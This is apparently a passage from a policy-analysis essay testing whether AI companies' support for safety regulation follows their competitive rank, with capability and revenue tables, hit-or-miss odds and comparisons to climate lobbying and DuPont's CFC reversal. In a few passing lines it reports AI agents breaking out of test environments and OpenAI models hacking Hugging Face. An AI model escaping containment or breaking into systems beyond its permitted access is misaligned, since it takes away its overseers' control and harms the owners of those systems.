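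Sacks might answer that the plan would entrench the leaders as a group, whether or not it changed their order. Amodei's own argument lends this some support. He argues that a company can pull the others towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this "works better if you are the leading company". Someone who believes that has a safety reason to stay ahead as well as a commercial one, and will find it easy to favor rules that protect the lead. Amodei admits the tension, since staying ahead also speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

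Anthropic accepted some constraints without waiting for Congress. Amodei announced that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

A delay that applies only to the leader shrinks its lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead and lost six weeks, its chance of beating a single rival would fall from about 56 percent to 53 percent under Gan's formula. That loss is small, and perhaps smaller in practice because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. But none of the commercial theories predicts that a leader would unilaterally give up part of its lead, and Anthropic did so while preparing to sell shares to the public.

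## Whether firms changed their stance when their rank changed

Anthropic and Meta have been on opposite sides of most disputes about safety rules, but they differ in many ways besides rank. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, and it sells access to closed models. Meta is an advertising company that gave its models away for years. Any of these differences could explain why the two disagree, so we can learn little about the effect of rank by comparing them.

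Following one company over time is a better test than comparing companies, because a company's founders, beliefs and business model change slowly while its rank can change in weeks. If a company starts to support rules when it takes the lead, or turns against them when it falls behind, rank is a likely cause. A stance that never changes contradicts the leader-laggard pattern only if the company moved between laggard and leader while holding it. A company that always trailed and always opposed rules fits the pattern, but its opposition could also come from a chief executive who dislikes regulation.

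### Who was ahead, and when

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since. A one-point lead therefore equaled about two months of progress in August 2024 and less than one month in 2026.

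The table shows the score of each company's best released model on four dates, and the annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | End of July 2023 | End of August 2024 | End of November 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, capability | 126.2 | 129.1 | 150.3 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic, capability | 119.5 | 130.0 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Google, capability | 114.7 | 127.2 | 153.1 | 157.1 |
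| Meta, capability | 113.6 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 |
| OpenAI, revenue | About $1 billion | $2 to 5 billion | About $21 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Anthropic, revenue | Under $0.1 billion | $0.1 to 1 billion | About $9 billion | About $65 billion |

Most of the revenue figures come from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI's most important number*, and some of the early ones come from a chart that Voronoi made with Epoch AI's data. The figures for August 2024 are ranges between reports from the beginning and end of that year. OpenAI's $21 billion is the two firms' combined revenue of $30 billion at the end of 2025 minus Anthropic's $9 billion. Epoch AI warns in *AI companies*, the database behind much of this, that no single figure is completely reliable.

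Google and Meta have no revenue rows because most of their income is from advertising. Both had far more total revenue than the two start-ups on all four dates.

The lead in capability has usually been too brief for a firm to build a policy around. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. While California was considering SB 1047, from February to September 2024, the lead passed between OpenAI and Anthropic four times, starting and ending with OpenAI. Unsurprisingly, no company reversed its position on the bill with each change.

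Most of these leads were also smaller than the index's margin of error. Anthropic's 0.8-point lead in September 2026 equaled about three weeks of progress, and another version of the same index put OpenAI 0.3 points ahead. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, had the two companies tied at 53 points shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown. On the public evidence the two were level, though Anthropic may have been further ahead than the scores suggest, because Epoch AI's list of scored models does not include Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

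The change in rank is much clearer in revenue. OpenAI earned more than twice as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue in three months, roughly matching OpenAI by the end of March 2026, and was well ahead by August. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the whole payment when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some similar sales. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6 to 10 percent, which would leave Anthropic about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

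Ranking firms by computing power gives yet another order. In 2026, an analyst at FutureSearch ranked five developers and placed Anthropic first for its models but last for computing power, where Google was first. Anthropic has been catching up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But if computing power decides who leads, Anthropic has been a laggard the whole time it has supported binding rules.

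In the next table, "level" means that the companies' capability scores were too close to separate.

| Firm | Mid-2023 | August 2024 | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Behind. For testing and audits | Level on capability, far behind on revenue. Leaned towards the amended SB 1047 | Behind on revenue, and on capability behind Google. For SB 53 | Level with OpenAI on capability, ahead on revenue. For mandatory testing and a slowdown, but with a weak draft law |
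| Meta | Behind. Against the EU's rules | Level. Critical of SB 1047 | Far behind. Against state laws and the EU code | Behind. Against a slowdown |
| Google | Behind. Against strict EU duties | Slightly behind. Against SB 1047 unless amended | Briefly first. For overriding state laws | Third of these four. For a slowdown, in remarks |
| OpenAI | Ahead. For licences in Washington, against strict duties in Brussels | Level on capability, ahead on revenue. Against SB 1047 | Ahead on revenue, second on capability. For overriding state laws | Level with Anthropic on capability, behind on revenue. For a slowdown and a tougher California law |

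### Anthropic

Anthropic supported some kind of binding rule on all four dates. At the start of 2024, its revenue was about 4 percent of OpenAI's. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, its best model scored 144.4, behind OpenAI (150.0), xAI (146.9) and Google (145.8), and trailed the leader by nearly five months. A year later, its revenue was more than one and a half times OpenAI's, and it was still asking for rules.

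But Anthropic's requests changed a lot over that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei describes them as growing with the evidence. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic preferred transparency laws, which would let lawmakers learn enough to write narrower rules later.

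Amodei thought Mythos Preview had ended the uncertainty. He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

This account simplifies what happened. Amodei had already asked the Senate for testing and audits in July 2023, so his 2026 proposal was partly a return to an earlier one. In between, Anthropic weakened its requests, asking California to limit how far the state could act before any harm occurred.

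Anthropic's rank cannot explain how its requests changed in 2026, because they became weaker and then stricter again within six months while it stayed in the lead. The timing of the June proposal could support the leader-laggard pattern, since Anthropic demanded its strictest rules within a few months of overtaking OpenAI in revenue, and a company that gains from rules when it leads should want more of them as its lead grows. But the draft law that Politico published in October was much weaker. In June, Amodei wanted the government to authorize and inspect any private evaluators, while the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. His November principles were strict again.

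The June essay better explains part of this. Amodei wanted the power to block models to come with protections "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the October draft took that concern to an extreme by making officials prove everything to a court.

Anthropic's path counts against the pattern if firms are ranked by revenue, because the company was clearly a laggard for about three years, then became the leader, and supported binding rules both before and after. If firms are ranked by capability, we can't tell whether it does, because Anthropic was level with or behind its rivals on all four dates. The evidence from its years as a laggard is also weaker than it looks. In 2023 it supported rules that nobody had written yet, in 2024 it supported a bill that lawmakers had softened at its request, and in 2025 it supported a law that placed almost no burden on it.

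### Karpf's objection

Karpf has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's record. He writes that Amodei has consistently asked for regulation, but "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". Amodei wants the government to require other companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf expects him to revise any proposal that gets in Anthropic's way. Karpf thinks Amodei's fear of AI is genuine but matters less to him than Anthropic's commercial success, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing.

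Karpf uses the embedded evaluators as his main example. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic sooner or later. If they earn as much, the money will have to come from funders deeply invested in the company. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expects something closer to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before its collapse.

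The argument about pay is strong and would apply to evaluators at any company. The argument about enforcement is weaker as a criticism of Amodei, because he also asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but three months earlier Amodei had called for federal power to block models.

Karpf's account of Anthropic's motives would explain why its stance did not change when its rank did. A rule that matches what a company already does is easy for it to follow, whether it ranks first or fourth. The October draft also supports him, since it leaked a month after he predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals to suit itself.

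However, SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI and Google, because they had also already published safety frameworks. Amodei's November principles would leave Anthropic open to stricter state laws, and in the same month the company delayed training its next model without requiring its rivals to do the same. Karpf would not have predicted either move, although he could reply that a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a good reputation just before a stock market listing.

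It is also hard to imagine evidence that would refute him completely. Companies rarely ask for rules they cannot obey, so nearly every rule a company supports will seem to suit it. The best test would be a rule that burdens Anthropic more than its competitors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be one if it applied only to the world's strongest models.

### Meta

Meta opposed or criticized strict rules on all four dates, even as its rank changed. In August 2024 its largest Llama model scored 129.0, almost the same as OpenAI's best model. In late 2025, with Llama 4, Meta was about 20 points behind Google, a gap equal to well over a year of progress. By September 2026 its new Muse Spark models had brought it within about six months of the leader.

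Meta was never clearly ahead on capability, and its total revenue was always higher than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so there was no change in rank to test on either measure. Its record fits the pattern if rank is measured by capability, but it does little to show that rank was the reason for its stance.

Meta did change its business model, though. In 2024 its main complaint about SB 1047 was that developers of open models would be responsible for what strangers did with them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 as open models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. If openness was the main reason for Meta's resistance, the company should have become easier to persuade after April.

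Meta did not change its stance when its rank changed. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces the post in which Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call. Zuckerberg argued that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, because people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask and labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". He also said that Meta had delayed an AI agent for several months to work on its safety and security.

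Zuckerberg's mention of liability is striking because Meta had complained two years earlier about facing too much liability. The two positions are compatible, since Meta can control how people use a closed model in a way it never could with Llama. So the change in business model may have changed Meta's argument but not its conclusion. But Zuckerberg had also published an essay in August calling for an open-source future for AI, so the company has not entirely given up its old position.

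Barmann thinks Zuckerberg doesn't want anyone to hold Meta back while it catches up, as the pattern predicts for a laggard. But a general dislike of regulation explains Meta's stance at all four dates, including August 2024, when the company was close to the leading firms.

### Google

Google also pressed for lighter rules throughout, from Brussels in 2023 to Washington in 2025. Over those years it rose from well behind OpenAI to the top of the index, which Gemini 3 Pro reached on 18 November 2025.

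That looks like the change in rank the test needs, but it lasted only 23 days on Epoch AI's figures, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. Other rankings from that winter were also close. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported scores of 50 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed a newer Gemini model first in February. By September, Google was fourth on Epoch AI's index, narrowly behind the Chinese company Moonshot and more than four months behind the leader.

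A large company does not rewrite its lobbying positions because of a three-week lead. We don't know what Google would ask for if it led in capability by a year, as OpenAI did in 2023, so its capability ranking can't show whether a change in rank changes a firm's stance. Google led in total revenue and computing power on all four dates. By those measures, its lobbying was an exception to the pattern each time, but its rank did not change.

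Hassabis became friendlier to rules while Google was slipping from the front of the index, which is the opposite of what the pattern predicts. He said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone joined it, published a plan for outside testing that summer and backed the slowdown in September. But a chief executive's remarks are weak evidence, and Google's lobbyists had not supported a specific strict bill.

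### OpenAI

OpenAI's stance changed in nearly the reverse of the way the pattern predicts. It had the longest lead of any company when Altman asked for licences in 2023, as the pattern predicts. But it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when it had far more revenue than Anthropic and matched it on capability.

OpenAI may even have known that it was about to take a clear lead. Jason Kwon sent Wiener the company's letter against the bill on 21 August, and three weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135.8, almost six points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the pace of progress before that release, a six-point gain took about a year. OpenAI had presumably been testing o1-preview when Kwon sent the letter, so as far as its managers could tell, the company was probably a leader on every measure except total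 revenue and computing power.

OpenAI's turn against rules was smaller than it looks. The licences that Altman wanted would have come from a federal agency, and Kwon's main argument was that safety rules belonged in Washington. OpenAI could claim that until 2026 it consistently supported federal rules and opposed state ones. That claim does not explain its lobbying in Brussels, and it would be more convincing if OpenAI had supported a federal bill requiring testing before release. If we count only costly stances, OpenAI resisted binding rules from 2022 to 2025, when it was usually the leader.

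OpenAI changed direction in 2026. In August it asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had tried to avoid a year before, and in September it backed the slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment for competing labs to agree on something so critical. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and caught up with it on capability. The pattern predicts that a company that loses its lead will become less willing to accept rules, so OpenAI's behavior counts against the pattern both before and after it lost the lead.

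OpenAI may have changed its mind partly because it lost the lead, since a limit on all firms would stop Anthropic from pulling further ahead. But its stance had begun to change earlier. It supported New York's rewritten RAISE Act around the time Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, when OpenAI still earned more than twice as much as Anthropic. By the time it wrote to California in August, its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which would have given any company a reason to reconsider.

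### When Anthropic and OpenAI changed places

Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places in revenue in 2026, which allows one more comparison. Models were also becoming more dangerous, the public was more worried, and Congress was finally writing bills, but these changes would push every developer in roughly the same direction. The change in rank should push the two companies in opposite directions, with the new leader asking for more rules and the old one for fewer.

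Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for stricter rules. Anthropic went from calling for transparency laws to calling for mandatory testing, and OpenAI went from seeking exemptions to asking for a tougher law. Amodei had already noticed the change in June, when he wrote that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers "come around to the same positions". Google's chief AI executive also shifted toward stricter rules while his company fell in rank, and Meta did not change its stance while it was catching up.

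The test is small, with one swap between two companies and only a few months of evidence since. Anthropic might have asked for even more regulation if it had not been preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI might have asked for even less if its models had not broken out. A longer record could still show an effect of rank that the alarm of 2026 has hidden. So far, the largest change in rank since 2023 has coincided with the old and new leaders' stances moving closer together.

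## What the exceptions do to the theory

The leader-laggard theory describes how companies usually behave, so it can survive some exceptions, such as one odd post by Elon Musk. How much the exceptions weaken it depends on the share of its predictions that are wrong. All five developers took a side on SB 1047 in August 2024 and on Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, so the wrong predictions can be counted for those two events.

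### Counting the hits

A case counts as a hit if a leader supported the rule or a laggard opposed it, and as a miss otherwise. On SB 1047, OpenAI and Google count as leaders. Meta counts as a laggard because its AI models earned it almost nothing, and xAI because it was behind on everything. Anthropic is harder to classify, but it counts as a laggard here because the bill imposed compliance costs and Anthropic took in far less money than OpenAI or Google. For September 2026, the ranks are based on capability because that is what the slowdown was about.

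| Developer | Rank, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Result | Rank, September 2026 | Slowdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Against | Miss | Leader | For | Hit |
| Google | Leader | Against | Miss | Leader | For | Hit |
| Anthropic | Laggard | Leaned for | Miss | Leader | For | Hit |
| Meta | Laggard | Against | Hit | Laggard | Against | Hit |
| xAI | Laggard | For | Miss | Laggard | For | Miss |

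Suppose the pattern, if true, is right about any one company 80 percent of the time, and guessing is right half the time. The probability of a particular sequence of k hits and 5 − k misses is 0.8^k × 0.2^(5−k) if the pattern holds, and 0.5^5 if it predicts no better than guessing. Dividing the second number by the first gives the odds against the pattern. For SB 1047, with one hit, the odds are 0.03125 ÷ 0.00128, or about 24 to 1.

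| Hits out of five | If the pattern holds | If by chance | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | 0.03125 | 98 to 1 against |
| 1 | 0.00128 | 0.03125 | 24 to 1 against |
| 2 | 0.00512 | 0.03125 | 6 to 1 against |
| 3 | 0.02048 | 0.03125 | 1.5 to 1 against |
| 4 | 0.08192 | 0.03125 | 2.6 to 1 in favor |
| 5 | 0.32768 | 0.03125 | 10 to 1 in favor |

These odds measure only how much the five cases should shift a person's earlier belief. Someone who first thought the pattern four times as likely as chance would, after SB 1047, think chance about six times as likely as the pattern.

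Changing one company from a miss to a hit divides the odds against the theory by four, because 0.8 is four times 0.2, so the result depends heavily on how Anthropic is ranked. If capability decides its rank in 2024, Anthropic was a leader that leaned towards the bill, which raises the score to two in five and lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Google could also be called a laggard, since its best model was nearly six months behind Anthropic's. That would make three hits and lower the odds to 1.5 to 1. Ranking the firms by total revenue returns the score to one in five, with OpenAI as the hit and Meta as a miss.

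The slowdown favors the leader-laggard pattern by 2.6 to 1. Across both events, however, the pattern is right in five of ten cases, no better than chance, and the odds are about 9 to 1 against it. Recoding Anthropic for 2024 reduces those odds to a little over 2 to 1 against.

The result also depends on the choice of 80 percent. If the claim were only that the pattern is right 65 percent of the time, one correct prediction in five would count against it by about 3 to 1. A weaker claim is harder to refute but gives less information about what any company will do.

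### Why the ten cases are worth fewer than ten

The formula treats the companies' stances as independent, but they were not. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 for overlapping reasons, and Musk endorsed the bill while feuding with OpenAI. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Musk both answered Amodei within hours, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and caused widespread alarm.

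Some of these cases probably had a common cause, and merging them weakens the evidence both for and against the pattern. If OpenAI and Google count as one case, the pattern fits one of four cases on SB 1047, and the odds against it drop from 24 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the three leaders of September 2026 were responding to the same alarm and count as one case, the pattern fits two of three cases on the slowdown, the odds are almost exactly even, and the best evidence for the pattern in 2026 disappears.

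Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also each appear twice in the table, and neither changed his mind between the two events. People remember SB 1047 partly because the companies lined up so strangely, so a test that includes it is biased against the pattern. The odds suggest that the pattern does no better than guessing, but the difference between 24 and 10 should carry no weight.

### Four repairs

A defender of the leader-laggard pattern could answer that it is basically right but needs a qualification. Several have come up in these cases. Each is useful only if it rules out some outcomes, because a qualification that fits any stance a firm might take can't explain why the firm took the one it did.

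One way to repair the theory is to assume that who gains depends on the type of rule. Leaders should then want a halt, laggards should want a ceiling, and no firm should want a rule that imposes compliance costs but exempts the small competitors those costs might have driven out. SB 1047 was a rule of this last type, so the revised theory predicts that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI would all oppose it. That prediction is right for the first three and wrong for Anthropic and xAI, which is more accurate than the prediction based on rank.

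The slowdown is hard to use as a test of the theory because a speed limit can work as a ceiling or as a halt, depending on whom it binds, and in September Amodei had not said which he meant. Analysts who classify the rule after the companies respond can make the theory fit any response. For a real test, they would have to classify it beforehand, from its text.

Another way to repair the theory is to add that compliance costs can't price out rich rivals. This explains the opposition of 2024 well, but it also implies that a large developer wouldn't spend serious money supporting a compliance-cost rule that exempts small ones. Anthropic has come close to doing that. It gave $20 million to a political network that wants stronger safeguards, at a time when the main state laws exempted almost all small developers. If big developers wanted to use rules against start-ups, they would also have asked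 for low thresholds, but Altman asked for the opposite in 2023, and so did OpenAI in 2025.

A defender can also count only the stances that a firm or its leader risks something by taking. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) makes a fairly strong case for this. Musk risked nothing by offering Amodei three words of support. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy", and as of 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. Grech contrasts this with Anthropic, which in February refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump barred it from federal systems.

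The contrast is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic faced those consequences over its position on military uses, seven months before the essay. This shows that the company will put up with a lot for its views, but not that it would face similar consequences for a slowdown. Altman had also offered more than three words, since he had promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had.

Discarding the remarks helps the pattern less than one might expect. It removes Musk's post on SB 1047, the most cited exception, but keeps the formal letters from OpenAI and Google, which are stronger evidence against the pattern. Only one of the four remaining cases on SB 1047 fits. On the slowdown, only the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI remain, and both fit. In total, three of six cases fit, with odds of nearly 4 to 1 against the pattern. These odds are less unfavorable than before mainly because there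 are fewer cases.

### Beliefs and rivalries

The last repair to the theory is that the beliefs or personal dislikes of the person in charge override the company's rank. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) gives the best evidence for the part about belief. A 62-page transcript shows Amodei debating the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in tech. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI companies could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Eight years later, Brockman was funding the campaign against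 state AI laws.

Alexander also points out that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

Amodei recorded this belief before Anthropic had any rank to protect, an advantage the rest of the material lacks. It shows that he did not invent the fear for commercial reasons. It doesn't show that the fear decides what his company asks for in a particular bill. Anthropic's weak draft law of October 2026, which leaked the day after Alexander's essay came out, is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

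Predicting each company's stance from its leader's stated beliefs gives the right answer in eight of the same ten cases. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all warned publicly of catastrophe by August 2024, and Zuckerberg had not. On this basis, the first four companies would support both measures and Meta would oppose both. The two misses are OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047. But a high score is easier to get on cases that are already known. Outside the ten, the prediction fails for xAI, which stayed silent on California's SB 53 in 2025 although Musk still said he feared AI. Google is also a doubtful case, because Demis Hassabis runs its AI division but not its lobbying.

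In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Cowen (2026) thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best served if their own company won. On this view, they worry about safety but worry more about losing. Cowen proposes computing power as the test, because it costs money, and notes that investment in it was intensifying while the chief executives talked about slowing down.

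That is worth watching, but it can't distinguish Cowen's explanation from a sincere wish for a slowdown, because in Gan's race model a company that wants everyone to slow down keeps racing until they do. Rivalry also explains Altman's and Musk's replies better than Amodei's proposal, since Amodei was ahead of them when he asked for the slowdown. If rivalry were the explanation, a chief executive would not accept a rule that lets a rival he distrusts catch up, so Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 is a small point against it.

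With so many possible repairs, some version of the theory had a good chance of fitting by luck. Five companies can each support or oppose a bill, which gives 32 possible line-ups. Four repairs that a defender can use or leave out give 16 versions of the theory. If every version predicted a different line-up, there would be a 50% chance that one of them matched a random line-up perfectly. The versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but if someone devised a repair after looking at SB 1047, its fit with SB 1047 is not evidence for it.

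### Whether capture can explain a call for a pause

Cowen was replying to Alex Tabarrok, the economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with him. Tabarrok had argued that the standard model of regulatory capture does not apply to the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and Cowen agreed.

In the standard model of regulatory capture, an industry uses the state to keep newcomers out while its own members carry on as before. Taxi licences, the usual example, limit the number of drivers and let existing licence holders charge more. A pause in AI development, by contrast, restrains the companies that ask for it, because it delays the next model, which is the product their investors are paying for.

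David Sacks has accused Amodei of regulatory capture more than once, but a remark by the investor Gavin Baker on Sacks's own podcast in August weakened that accusation. Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026). This account is second-hand, but if Amodei did expect that, asking for a slowdown would go strongly against his commercial interests, because he would be giving up the dominance he thought Anthropic was about to achieve.

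Critics reply that a halt protects a lead. Tursor (2026), in *[A Necessary Abomination] Freeze the Board*, asks why the leading companies want a halt just when technology has begun to threaten the conditions that keep them ahead. He lists the threats: smaller models that beat the big ones at specialized work, companies that improve models on their own data, ways of training across scattered hardware, and governments that want AI from somewhere other than America.

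Whether a halt protects a lead depends on what the leader expects to happen without one. Take a company three months ahead, with about a 56 percent chance of beating its nearest rival by Gan's formula. If it expects the rival to draw level, a halt would keep its chance from falling to 50 percent. If it expects its lead to grow to nine months, a halt would keep its chance from rising to 67 percent. Amodei says AI now speeds up AI research, which points towards a growing lead, while Tursor thinks the lead is eroding. The reply holds only if Tursor is right and the companies privately agree with him.

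His list raises a further difficulty, because a slowdown at the frontier would not cover small specialized models or training runs in countries outside the agreement. Most of the threats he lists could keep growing while the leaders waited. The reply works much better against a rule that covers everyone. Adam Thierer worried about such a rule in response to an open letter of July 2026, in which AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that he found it outrageous for America's two leading labs to want global constraints on the entire sector.

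Doctorow (2026) proposes a different motive in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*. He argues that the big AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models, so a moratorium could rescue them by removing the competition. But that would rescue every company that is losing money, whether it is ahead or behind, so this motive doesn't explain why leaders and laggards would disagree. It also fits Anthropic badly, since even Karpf describes the company as profitable.

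Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, avoids Tabarrok's objection by dropping the word "capture". He argues that nobody needs to capture a regulator when big business originates the regulations. This fits Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which came out a month later, fairly well. But companies of any rank can draft a bill, so his argument doesn't restore the leader-laggard pattern.

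Tabarrok's point holds for a pause or a ceiling but is weaker for a halt that binds everyone. It has little bearing on ordinary testing rules, where it is still reasonable to suspect regulatory capture.

### Firms that wanted climate regulation

In other industries, unlike in AI, a large number of companies take positions on the same bill. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the political scientist Kennard (2020) studied why American firms lobbied for a cap on carbon emissions that would raise their own costs. Kennard thinks they did so because the cap would raise their competitors' costs more.

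In the model, two firms sell the same product. Each has some amount of what Kennard calls green capital, meaning anything that makes the regulation cheaper to obey, such as a newer plant or a contract for clean power. Stricter regulation raises a firm's profit only if the firm has more than twice its rival's green capital, so that the rule adds less than half as much to its cost per unit as to its rival's.

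Suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and each firm earns a profit of 16 before the rule. The rule adds 2 to the dirtier firm's cost per unit and 0.5 to the cleaner firm's. The cleaner firm's profit rises to 18.8, and the dirtier firm's falls to 8. If the rule instead adds 1.33 to the cleaner firm's cost per unit, its profit falls to 14.3. It still has lower costs and earns more than its rival, but it earns less than it did before the rule, so it should oppose the rule.

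The requirement loosens with more firms. In an industry of five, by the same algebra, a firm gains if its rivals' costs rise on average by more than 1.25 times as much as its own. This result doesn't help explain Anthropic's support for safety laws by its head start on safety paperwork, because the model is about costs that grow with every unit sold, as a carbon price does. An audit costs the same whether a developer answers a million questions or a billion, so it gives rivals no reason to sell less or charge more, and the gain disappears.

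Kennard tested the idea on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a national cap-and-trade bill that passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but never passed the Senate. The data cover 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. Kennard estimated each firm's exposure from its location, since firms in places that get their electricity from coal would pay more. Kennard then calculated the share of each firm's competitors in such places, using either local coal use or local coal reserves to identify them.

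Firms whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to lobby for the bill. By either measure, firms were around 70 percent more likely to do so when their competitors' exposure was one standard deviation higher, though few firms lobbied for the bill at all. The estimates come from the firms with complete data, 531 for one measure and about 2,700 for the other, and Kennard calls them "purely correlational". A firm's own exposure made no significant difference.

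Market share, the closest thing in the study to a firm's rank, made no significant difference. The regression table in the appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* gives it a negative coefficient on one measure and a positive one on the other, both smaller than their margins of error. The margins are wide enough that rank could still have had some effect, but the same data showed a clear effect of relative cost.

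The individual cases fit this explanation. Alcoa, which got nearly 70 percent of the power for its aluminum smelters from hydroelectric dams, was among the bill's loudest supporters. Noranda, a competitor with a single smelter that ran mostly on coal power, threatened to move to Mexico. Xcel Energy is stronger evidence because its stance changed while its rank did not. It was the largest electricity provider in Colorado when it opposed a state renewable energy standard in 2004. It then discovered that the standard hurt its competitors' old gas plants far more than its own, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one.

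### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made the same kind of reversal with much more at stake. It was the world's dominant producer of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger, and spent the next decade resisting regulation.

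Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. Consumers and regulators had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, which left American producers with too many factories and prices that barely rose for a decade. Then in 1985 British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and strict American rules began to look inevitable. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFC production. It backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required a 50 percent cut by the year 2000, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

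DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs and which few companies had the chemical engineering to make. Customers would never have switched voluntarily, so the market existed only if governments created it. A refrigerator maker could absorb the price because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, adds that DuPont had patented a process for the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents around the time of the Protocol.

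Relative cost alone does not easily explain DuPont's position. With the 1980 patent, DuPont already had an advantage over its competitors, yet it opposed regulation and soon stopped paying for research on substitutes. The advantage became a reason to support rules only once the old business was doing badly and some kind of regulation was coming anyway. Rank explains even less, because DuPont was first both when it opposed regulation and when it supported it.

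*Du Pont*, a critical history from Greenpeace, shows how slow the change was. In 1986 the industry group that DuPont had helped to set up was still calling the science too uncertain, and in 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." DuPont opposed unilateral regulation because American producers had lost about 20 percent of the world market to the American ban on spray cans while European companies kept selling. It wanted a rule that bound the Europeans too. Amodei argues along the same lines when he asks for a slowdown that other companies have to join.

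DuPont supported the treaty but could not control what followed. Congress taxed the windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without such chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe still think the producers gained a lot, and recommend that regulators look for such coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

### Relative cost against rank

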